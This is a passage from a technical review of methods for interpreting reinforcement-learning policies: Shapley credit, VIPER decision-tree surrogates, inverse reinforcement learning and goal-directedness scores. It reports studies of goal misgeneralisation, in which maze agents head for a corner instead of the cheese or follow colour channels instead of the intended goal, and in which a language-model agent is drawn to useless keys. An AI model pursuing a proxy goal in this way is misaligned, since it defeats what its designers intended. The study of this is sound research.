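The maze policy's input image is 64 pixels wide, so each square of a 25 × 25 maze is less than three pixels across. A mask as wide as the one used for Atari would blur the cheese together with the walls around it. Replacing only the cheese with floor would be more informative.

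### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Altering one part of the picture at a time can also miss information that appears twice. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. Suppose either item is enough to make the car turn right, and with neither it turns at random. Hiding only one of them changes nothing, so someone testing one item at a time would conclude that neither matters.

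Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. In the example, v is the probability of turning right. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change when input i becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

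Two inputs can be added in two orders. The arrow raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first, and adds nothing if it is added after the distance. Its credit is the average, ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, and the distance gets the same. The table compares this car with one that ignores the distance.

| Car | Both known | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
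|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses either item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uses only the arrow | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The credits add up to the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none, here 0.5. Two inputs get equal credit if they make the same difference when added to any combination of the others, and an input that never makes a difference gets none. If two policies are mixed, their credits mix in the same proportions. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing credit has all these properties.

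### Actions, value estimates and performance

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, pointed out that researchers had been applying the method to agents without settling what the credits explained. The output v can be the probability of an action, an estimate of future reward, or the reward the agent actually collects. An input can matter for one of these but not another.

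If a car reaches a junction where both roads are equally long, a sign that makes it turn left contributes to its action but not to its performance. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the expected reward is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position would estimate 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the estimate to 8, so the row gets a credit of −0.5 for the value estimate. The row gets no credit for performance, because the agent goes north in either row.

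Noughts and crosses gives the opposite result. A perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is always zero and no square gets credit for that estimate. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent needs to see those squares to block the third, so they get the most credit for performance.

Beechey and colleagues measure performance as the agent's expected reward from one state onwards, with some inputs hidden in that state but none hidden in any other. Revealing an input can lower this reward. In one state of a five-square grid from their 2025 paper, the expected reward is 6.83 with neither coordinate known, 7 with only x known, 6.5 with only y known and 7 with both known. The credit is about 0.33 for x and about −0.17 for y. The credit for y is negative because knowing y alone makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong direction.

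Credit for actions is the most relevant of the three for finding out what a policy responds to. Credit for performance depends on a reward function. With the training reward, it would measure how each input affects the mouse's chances of getting the cheese, even in a maze where the mouse heads for the corner.

The credits also apply to one state at a time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers calculate them for every state in an episode, or in many episodes, to explain a whole policy. Averaging the credits may not help, because Beechey and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for their preferred version, an input's average credit for any action is exactly zero over the states the agent visits. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this but lose the direction of the effect.

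Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and that any explanation people build on them needs testing. In 2023, for example, they gave a reasonable-sounding explanation of why a taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

### Recent tests on small policies

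Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to estimate them. They compared the estimates with exact values for an agent playing a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. That limit would still allow typical errors of up to 0.1, which is not negligible compared with credits like the 0.25 in the road-sign example.

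Beechey and Şimşek also tried versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably, but there were no exact values to compare the estimates with. In one example, recent guesses got the most credit and unused rows got none, which makes sense for this game. They say that user studies are still needed to show whether such explanations help people, and when the estimates become unreliable.

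The maze policy receives 12,288 numbers at every step, three colour values for each pixel, so exact credits for all of them are impractical to compute. Grouping the pixels into cheese, mouse and walls would leave only eight combinations to test, but someone would have to decide what the image should look like without the walls.

### What replaces a missing input

A network always receives a complete input, so "removing" part of it means replacing that part with something else. Saliency maps and Shapley values both depend on the replacement, and changing it can change the result completely.

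Huber and colleagues measured this with a test that starts from a fully covered frame and uncovers pixels in order of salience, about 1% at a time. If a map marks the pixels that matter, the network's output should recover quickly. For their Pac-Man agent, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the test also covered the frame in black, compared with 0.53 for a random map. When the test used random noise instead, they scored 0.54 and the random map scored 0.85. Maps made with grey patches scored 2.98 when the test used noise, but only about the same as a random map when it used black. Blurring did not solve the problem, and none of the five methods did well in every version of the test.

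Shapley values commonly use one of two rules to fill in missing inputs. The conditional rule draws them from states that the agent visits and that match the known inputs. The marginal rule draws them from any visited state, whether or not it matches, so it can produce combinations of inputs that never occur.

Suppose the car follows the arrow and visits only two junctions, one with an arrow to the right and 10 miles, the other with an arrow to the left and 2 miles. Under the conditional rule, a distance of 10 miles identifies the junction, so the car always turns right there even when the arrow is hidden, and the arrow and the distance each get a credit of 0.25. Under the marginal rule, the hidden arrow points right half the time whatever the distance, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets nothing.

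Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also uses this rule, and *ReShap* (2026) warns that carelessly masking features can produce unfamiliar states and unreliable credits. But the conditional rule measures how much each input reveals about the action, which is different from what the policy responds to.

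The conditional and marginal rules would divide credit differently for the two grass-and-sand agents of Déletang and colleagues, one of which followed the floor and the other the pill. In mazes with the usual pairing, either the floor or the pill is enough to predict which arm an agent will choose, so the conditional rule would give the floor and the pill about 0.25 each for both agents. The marginal rule would give nearly all the credit to the floor for the first agent and to the pill for the second. To calculate the marginal credit, a researcher would have to run the agents in mazes with unusual combinations of floor and pill, which Déletang and colleagues created by moving the pill.

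## Comparing many agents trained in the same way

Running the same training program twice usually produces two different networks. Each run uses a training seed, a random number that sets the network's starting weights and the order or choice of its training levels. If one network goes to the corner instead of the cheese, another from the same program might not, so studying a single network cannot show whether an explanation applies to the training procedure or only to that network.

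Mini and colleagues compared thirteen maze networks, but each had trained with the cheese in a different region, so the comparison only partly separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the training levels. To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers have to repeat the training and change only the seed. To isolate the effect of the levels, they have to vary the levels deliberately and train several agents on each version.

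### Two findings from 2022

Langosco and colleagues reported that their yellow-line agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to get to the gem. They found the behaviour in several training runs with different seeds, but agreement among a few agents is limited evidence. If five agents all behave alike, for example, up to 45% of agents trained the same way could still behave differently, at the 95% confidence level.

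The team also tested their maze networks, which had been trained with different cheese regions, by placing the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but they still used location as a stand-in for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

This surprised the team, because the cheese isn't always in the corner square when the region is larger than one square. In a 5 × 5 region, it is elsewhere in over 90% of levels. But going to the region first adds only a few steps, so training hardly discourages it.

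### A thousand small agents

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to repeat the yellow-line experiment and found a problem with its images. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the network. This shrinking made the line invisible in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem invisible in about 20%.

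An agent that went to whichever object it could see, and otherwise chose at random, would therefore reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The original 89% is well above this, so it still suggests a preference for the gem. But the agent could see both objects in at most about half the levels, so the evidence is weaker than 102 cases would suggest.

To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew new lines and gems in pure colours and used only 5 × 5 mazes, in which the shapes stayed visible. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Like the original agent, the first one they trained in this simpler game preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

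They then trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Most experimental conditions had 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Each agent faced the same 1,000 test levels for every pair of objects, so the standard error of its score was at most 1.6 percentage points.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object would therefore reach it first in about 80% of levels, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. A score near 50% means no preference, and one well above 80% suggests that the agent avoids the other object.

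They also recorded how many steps each agent took, to distinguish a changed preference from a loss of ability. A trained agent usually needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96.

### Colour channels

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at reaching either object.

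A preference for colour over shape does not explain why a green line attracts more agents than a red one, since neither is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the explanation in how the network receives colour. Its input is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. The network can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid, only the green grid, or both. All three methods earn the same reward in training.

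The table shows what an agent that relied on one channel would see in each test, against a black background.

| Objects | Agent using only red | Agent using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

The original mazes had textured backgrounds with colours spread unevenly across the colour channels, which might have made some objects easier to see. The researchers therefore trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines against the gem became much more alike. Between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

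If this account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, which they can barely see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression in which each agent was one data point. The choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variance in the choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). With 100 agents, the true figure could plausibly be between about 42% and 68%.

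They had expected a closer relationship. Sampling error probably explains very little of the other 44%, because each score comes from 1,000 levels. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to scores that bunch near 20% and 80%. The rest would have to come from real differences between agents that the choice between red and green lines does not measure.

One such difference may be how much the agents respond to shape. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had relied only on the green channel, it would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both colour and shape, and that shape influenced its choices more.

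They conclude that the apparent preference for shape comes from the arbitrary choice of a colour channel. This seems only partly right. An agent that uses only the green channel sees a green line and a yellow gem as equally bright. If an agent consistently chooses the line, it must be responding either to shape or to the gem's red component, and in the second case it is not using only the green channel. The channel may determine which objects the agent can see, and shape may then determine which of them it chooses.

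Another experiment suggests that even this explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible in only one channel, so they expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when they let the agents pursue either a yellow line or a red gem, about half went for each. The choice of channel cannot explain this split, and the researchers could not explain it either.

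Some of these agents may have avoided the yellow line because green had never been part of their goal. In other tests, agents trained on the red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken blue and green lines for walls. Testing the agents with a single yellow line and measuring how long they took to reach it would help check this.

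### Rare agents

The largest group had 512 agents, trained to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. The researchers tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair. They then searched the results for unusual agents.

Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The other highly capable agents either followed shape rather than colour or had a weaker preference. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-9510 lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines.

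A search through so many measurements will always turn up some extreme cases, but most of these are probably not accidents of sampling, because each result comes from 1,000 levels. An exception is an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. Its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers consider the cycle a likely statistical artefact.

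Finding one such agent in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of seeing none. Small comparisons can therefore establish what most agents do, but they provide little evidence about rare behaviour.

### Changing the training levels

Differences between seeds show the effect of chance, but not of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested the effect of the levels by varying the share in which the cheese was placed at random rather than in the top-left corner of the maze. The shares ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% also tested. The mazes were 13 × 13 grids with randomly placed walls. The researchers trained eight agents for each combination of share and training method, each for 200 million steps.

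They then tested the agents on 256 levels with the cheese placed at random. With ordinary training, agents did badly on these levels unless at least about 10% of their training levels had randomly placed cheese. The researchers also scored each agent as if its goal had been to reach the corner, although they never used this score in training. Agents that did badly at finding the cheese were good at reaching the corner, and they still found the cheese when it was in the corner. Their low scores therefore came mainly from the goal they pursued, not a loss of ability.

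A theorem in the paper helps explain why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose the best possible reward in any level is at most 1. If 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward may therefore produce such an agent, and this happened in the experiments.

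The researchers compared ordinary training with regret-based methods, which select levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. One method stores these levels and replays them, and another also makes copies with small changes. In the corner mazes, the regret-based methods used levels with the cheese away from the corner more often than ordinary training did. They all produced agents that found the cheese when it was placed at random in only 1% of the original levels. The strongest version, which was given the best possible reward for each level, produced such agents at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

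The share of useful levels that ordinary training needed depended on the task. It was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in mazes where a dish stood in for the cheese.

How the image was encoded also mattered. In the main dish experiments, six input channels showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the researchers used one channel for each, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to goal misgeneralisation. Adding channels for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. This supports the idea behind the colour-channel explanation, that an object's encoding can affect which goal an agent learns. The evidence is stronger here because the researchers changed the encoding directly.

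Averages over eight agents can hide differences between them. A middling score could mean that every agent misses the cheese half the time, or that half the agents always find it and half never do. The researchers also mapped success for each possible position of the cheese in one maze, using one agent from each condition. Even with some of the better methods, the agent failed to collect the cheese in some positions. Maps for all eight agents in each condition would show whether these failures came from the method or the seed.

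### Training history and training time

Brown and Young asked whether they could predict an agent's preferences from what it had been trained to pursue. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which produced another 96 agents. They later added 190 agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

They found that values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that were absent from the second goal. A feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive, and made the agent value the new feature less. Their model of this process gives every object a value

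v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, w holds ten adjustable numbers, and S determines how quickly each feature gains value. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target, 1/τ. If the process runs to completion, the new numbers are

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

In an invented example, the target is 5 and S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1. Training on a red cross makes "cross" worth 4 and "red" worth 1. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a red ring about 95% of the time it reached either, because the sigmoid of 4 − 1 is 0.95. Further training on a red ring raises that object's value from 1 to 5, making "red" worth 1.8 and "ring" worth 3.2. "Cross" is still worth 4, so the model predicts that the agent would prefer a red cross to the red ring it had just been trained to reach.

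The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage fitted worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

This is good evidence that training history has regular effects, but Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. They argue that having many similar histories partly compensates. An average over dozens of agents can reveal a general pattern, such as the stronger effect of shape, but a surprising preference in one agent could still be due to its random seed.

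Brown and Young's result about shape also does not necessarily contradict the earlier preference for a yellow gem. In the original yellow-line mazes, a visible line or gem often took up only one to four pixels of the network's input, which left little shape to recognise. They used 8 × 8 mazes and 128 × 128 pixel images, so their objects were much clearer.

An explanation can depend on when training stops, even with the same seed and levels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through training in a grid without inner walls. In the run it illustrates, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top left but passed through the cheese if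 it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

Behaviour stayed roughly the same within each phase and changed quickly between them. A researcher who tested the agent in the middle phase would have described it as seeking the corner and collecting cheese on the way, a description that would soon have been wrong. Elliott and colleagues' theory, which they tested with 25 training seeds, predicts that learning moves from simple policies that earn less reward to more complex ones that earn more.

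Longer training does not always prevent misgeneralisation within a practical time. In the dish mazes, with 0.1% useful levels, after 200 million steps agents from ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising. With fewer useful levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### Cost and retraining

Comparisons like these used to take a lot of computation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put the computation needed to train one agent at 40 GPU-hours in the original game and about 40 GPU-minutes in their simpler version with small mazes. At those rates, training 1,000 agents would take about 670 GPU-hours in the simpler version and 40,000 in the original, or more than four and a half years on a single GPU.

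Using a game that takes less compute may also lead to different conclusions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their small mazes might not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalisations. More complex agents might have a real preference for colour or shape even if these agents did not. Their result shows that retraining can change a preference, but not how often this would happen with larger mazes or other tasks.

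The regression studies focus on a maze policy from one training run. Two of its three coefficients kept their sign in all thirteen networks, but that result is still consistent with about 20% of networks differing. Details such as the squares where the mouse turns back, or the relative strength of two distances, could easily change with the seed.

Repeating that study is now more practical. The 2025 corner-maze agents had simpler mazes and images than the original maze policy. They trained for the same 200 million steps, but each ordinary run took only about 40 minutes on an A100 GPU, so training a hundred such agents would take fewer than 70 GPU-hours. A researcher could train them all with cheese in the same 5 × 5 region, fit the same regression to each, and report how widely the coefficients vary.

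## Fitting decision trees and goals to a whole policy

Most studies of the maze policy concern one choice, the turn at the decision square. A full account would predict the policy's action in every state. Researchers try to build such accounts either by training a simpler program to copy the policy or by looking for a goal that would make its actions sensible.

### Copying a policy with a decision tree

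The simpler copy is called a surrogate model. It is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. A person can follow a small tree by hand, and a computer can prove properties of a tree that would take far too long to prove for a network.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for extracting a tree from a trained network. It works in rounds:

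1. Run the network in its environment and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network takes there.
3. Resample the records so that states where a wrong action would be costly appear more often, and fit a tree to the result.
4. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the action the network would have taken, add them to the records, and fit a new tree.

After many rounds, the tree that performs best in further tests becomes the surrogate. The fourth step matters because the tree's mistakes lead it to states the network never visits. Without labels for those states, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

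The weight of a state s in the third step is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the network can expect after taking action a, V(s) is the total it can expect after its own choice, and the minimum runs over all the actions. If every action leads to much the same reward, the weight is close to zero.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an invented example. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. A large reward lies near the left end, but the agent must turn down at one particular square to reach it. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. The best policy goes left and then down. Always going left differs from this policy in only one square but earns nothing, while always going right differs in almost every square but earns nearly the full reward. Counting matched actions therefore favours "always left", while VIPER's weights favour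 "always right".

This is sensible for getting a working controller that can be checked for safety, which was VIPER's purpose. But it is a poor way to find out what a policy pursues, since the preferred copy heads for the opposite end of the row. The problem would be worse for the maze policy, which often does not pursue its training reward at all.

For networks that do not estimate Q, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If the mouse is in a corridor and goes forward with probability 0.96, with 0.01 for each of the other four actions, the weight is ln(0.96 / 0.01), about 4.6. At a decision square where it takes each branch with probability 0.485, the weight is ln(0.485 / 0.01), about 3.9. The decision square would therefore get slightly less weight than the corridor square, even though it reveals the most about the policy's preferences.

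VIPER produces compact trees. On the Atari game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score over 50 games, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. But a tree's size is only a loose guide to how complicated the policy is. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

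### Same actions, different reasons

The Pong tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle, whereas the network received images. None of the seven describes the opponent's paddle, which some Pong networks are known to use as a guide to where the ball is. If this network used it too, the tree had to reproduce the network's decisions from other information, and it still won every point. A perfect score therefore does not show that the tree and the network respond to the same things.

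A copy can also behave differently from the original in states that the tests missed. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off the walls, and the tree achieved the maximum score over 50 test runs. An automatic solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. The team repaired the tree by adding one question at the top and proved that the new tree never loses. The proof covers only the tree, and the team notes that the network may have other faults.

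Two trees can agree in every recorded state because the features they test coincide in those states. Suppose someone fits trees to the mouse's choices in mazes where cheese near the corner is always near the decision square too. One tree tests whether the cheese is near the corner, and the other tests whether the path to it is short.

| Position of the cheese | Tree that asks about the corner | Tree that asks about the path |
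|---|---|---|
| Near the corner, short path | Cheese | Cheese |
| Far from the corner, long path | Corner | Corner |
| Near the corner, long path | Cheese | Corner |
| Far from the corner, short path | Corner | Cheese |

If the recordings contain only the mazes in the top two rows, both trees are right every time, but they give opposite answers in the other mazes.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) showed in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that trained networks can differ in a similar way. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate an optimal taxi driver that had to complete five jobs before running out of fuel. They then used a model checker rather than sampled rollouts. A model checker is a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely it is to get there. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically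 and always completed the five jobs.

The order of importance of the inputs varied among these 82 networks. Some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's position, for example, and others were less. The researchers chose five networks with different rankings and gave them more jobs to complete. One network completed seven jobs 100% of the time, another 94%, and a third 17.6%, while the other two never did.

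This is strong evidence that identical behaviour on one task does not guarantee similar behaviour on a slightly longer one. It is weaker evidence that the rankings explain the difference, because the study does not compare networks that share a ranking, and those might have diverged just as much. In the longer task, the job counter also reaches values at which the original task would have ended, so the networks were responding to inputs they had little or no training on.

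Training a tree directly as the policy avoids the problem of unfaithful copies. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the tree that got stuck when someone moved the goal was itself the policy, so there was no copy to misrepresent it. Training a tree this way does not help someone who already has a network and wants to understand it.

### Working backwards to a reward

A decision tree describes how a policy's actions depend on the state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for an aim that would explain those actions, in the form of a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell set out the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

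In its simplest form, the analyst knows how the environment works and what the policy does in every state. For any candidate reward function, the analyst can calculate V(s′), the discounted reward the policy would collect from each state s′ onwards. The policy is optimal for that reward function if no single change of action would help. For every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

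where π(s) is the policy's action and each sum runs over the states that might come next. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, and those that satisfy all of them fit the behaviour.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a small example of the rewards that remain possible. A grid has white cells and shaded cells, the discount factor is 0.9, and the policy avoids the shaded cells on its way to the exit. All the inequalities reduce to two. White cells must have a reward of zero or less, and the reward for a shaded cell must be at most 2.539 times the reward for a white one. If a white cell has a reward of −1, a shaded cell could have a reward of −3 or −300. The number 2.539 equals 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and comes from comparing a two-cell route through one shaded cell with a detour of four white cells.

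A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, since every policy is then optimal. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual way to choose among the candidate rewards. The analyst prefers rewards that are zero in most states and that make the policy's action better than the next-best action by as much as possible. The analyst assumes this preference rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

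The preference can work well when the true reward is simple. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recovered a reward function from an optimal policy in a 16 × 16 grid in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward's cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and an unrelated reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward chose the same action as the original in 94% of states. Some of the roughly fifteen other states may have ties between equally good actions. But this was an easy case, because the researchers could see the whole policy and it was optimal for some reward.

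### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The maze policy is not optimal for any obvious goal, and it chooses its actions partly at random. For such a policy, we can measure how well a goal predicts the behaviour, allowing for mistakes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal score for this, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

Take a candidate utility function, which gives a value to each outcome. An agent pursuing it imperfectly should choose more useful actions more often. The model of such an agent is

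π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the expected utility after action a, given that the agent will go on making mistakes of the same kind, and the sum runs over all the actions a′. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. Among all policies with the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does.

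The score is the improvement over random guessing when β has its best value:

score = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1 / n)) ]

Here the expectation is over the observed policy's behaviour, the sum runs over its decisions, and n is the number of actions available. The algorithm finds the best β by raising it when the observed policy earns more utility than the model and lowering it when the policy earns less.

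MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is ln 2, and the model also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

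Doubling the utility does not change the score, because β halves. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, but with a negative β, so the sign of β has to be reported with the score. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between two actions to 32 for twenty choices among five, so raw scores from long and short mazes are not comparable.

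The team tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid with a goal in the top-right corner, a cliff along the top row, and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The test policies were optimal except for a fixed share of random actions. The team scored each policy against the true reward and against the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

| Share of random actions | Score with the true reward | Score with a fitted utility |
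|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the policies become more random, as they should, but the drop in the middle column is surprisingly large. An optimal policy scored 37.8 with the true reward in a separate experiment, so making one action in ten random seems to remove over 90% of the score, even though the policy still heads for the same goal.

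The likely reason is that the model assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A policy that acts at random a tenth of the time is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless wrong turn. The model can fit this only with a low β, which makes it predict near-random behaviour everywhere else. An agent that has the goal may therefore still score low because its mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

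In the separate experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score with the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, and rose slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. They explain the general decline by noting that many policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. The score with a fitted utility stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the goal and a utility function covering only that part predicted its behaviour well.

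The score depends heavily on the outcomes the analyst considers. If the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If it leaves out whatever the policy is pursuing, the score can be close to zero. Because the score compares the policy with random behaviour, a fixed reaction with no aim behind it can also score high. An analyst can check for this by comparing "agent" and "device" explanations of the behaviour, as *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes.

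In Rajcic and Søgaard's grid without cheese, every behaviour scores zero, which is also the highest possible score there. They mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities first and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities. This would help distinguish a mouse that does not want the cheese from one that cannot find it.

### Goal fitting since 2025

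Brown and Young assumed the same kind of imperfect chooser when they fitted object ratings to their maze agents. They also tested whether an object's value is the sum of a value for its shape and a value for its colour. Adding special values for combinations, such as red crosses, did not improve the predictions. Ten numbers per network could therefore summarise the behaviour of networks with 4.8 million parameters fairly well.

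These results favour describing the agents by fixed values, but only on average. An agent could have consistent averages over a hundred mazes even if it always took the nearer object when that object was very close and followed a preference otherwise. Testing for this would require examining how each choice depended on the maze's layout.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a much larger agent, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, with the optimal policy for a stated goal. The model moved through a grid drawn in text. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The direction of an agent's mistakes can therefore reveal an attraction to something other than the stated goal, even when its success rate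 is as high as this model's 98.9%.

When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The paper says this bias lowered the model's success rate, from 75.5% without the key to 71.4% with it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, the four-point difference could easily be chance, but the preference for the route with the key is much better supported.

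### Two fixed goals in the maze

The simplest goal-based account of the maze policy gives it two goals, cheese worth C and the corner worth K, and a discount factor γ. Let p be the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and q the number of steps to the corner. An agent that maximised discounted value would choose the cheese when

C γ^p > K γ^q

or, taking logarithms,

ln(C / K) > (p − q) ln(1 / γ)

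The only distances in these inequalities are numbers of steps. Allowing the agent to visit the corner first and come back for the cheese adds C γ^(2q + p) to the right-hand side of the first inequality, and this term also measures distance only in steps. Random mistakes would turn the sharp cutoff into a gradual change in probability but would not introduce any other distance.

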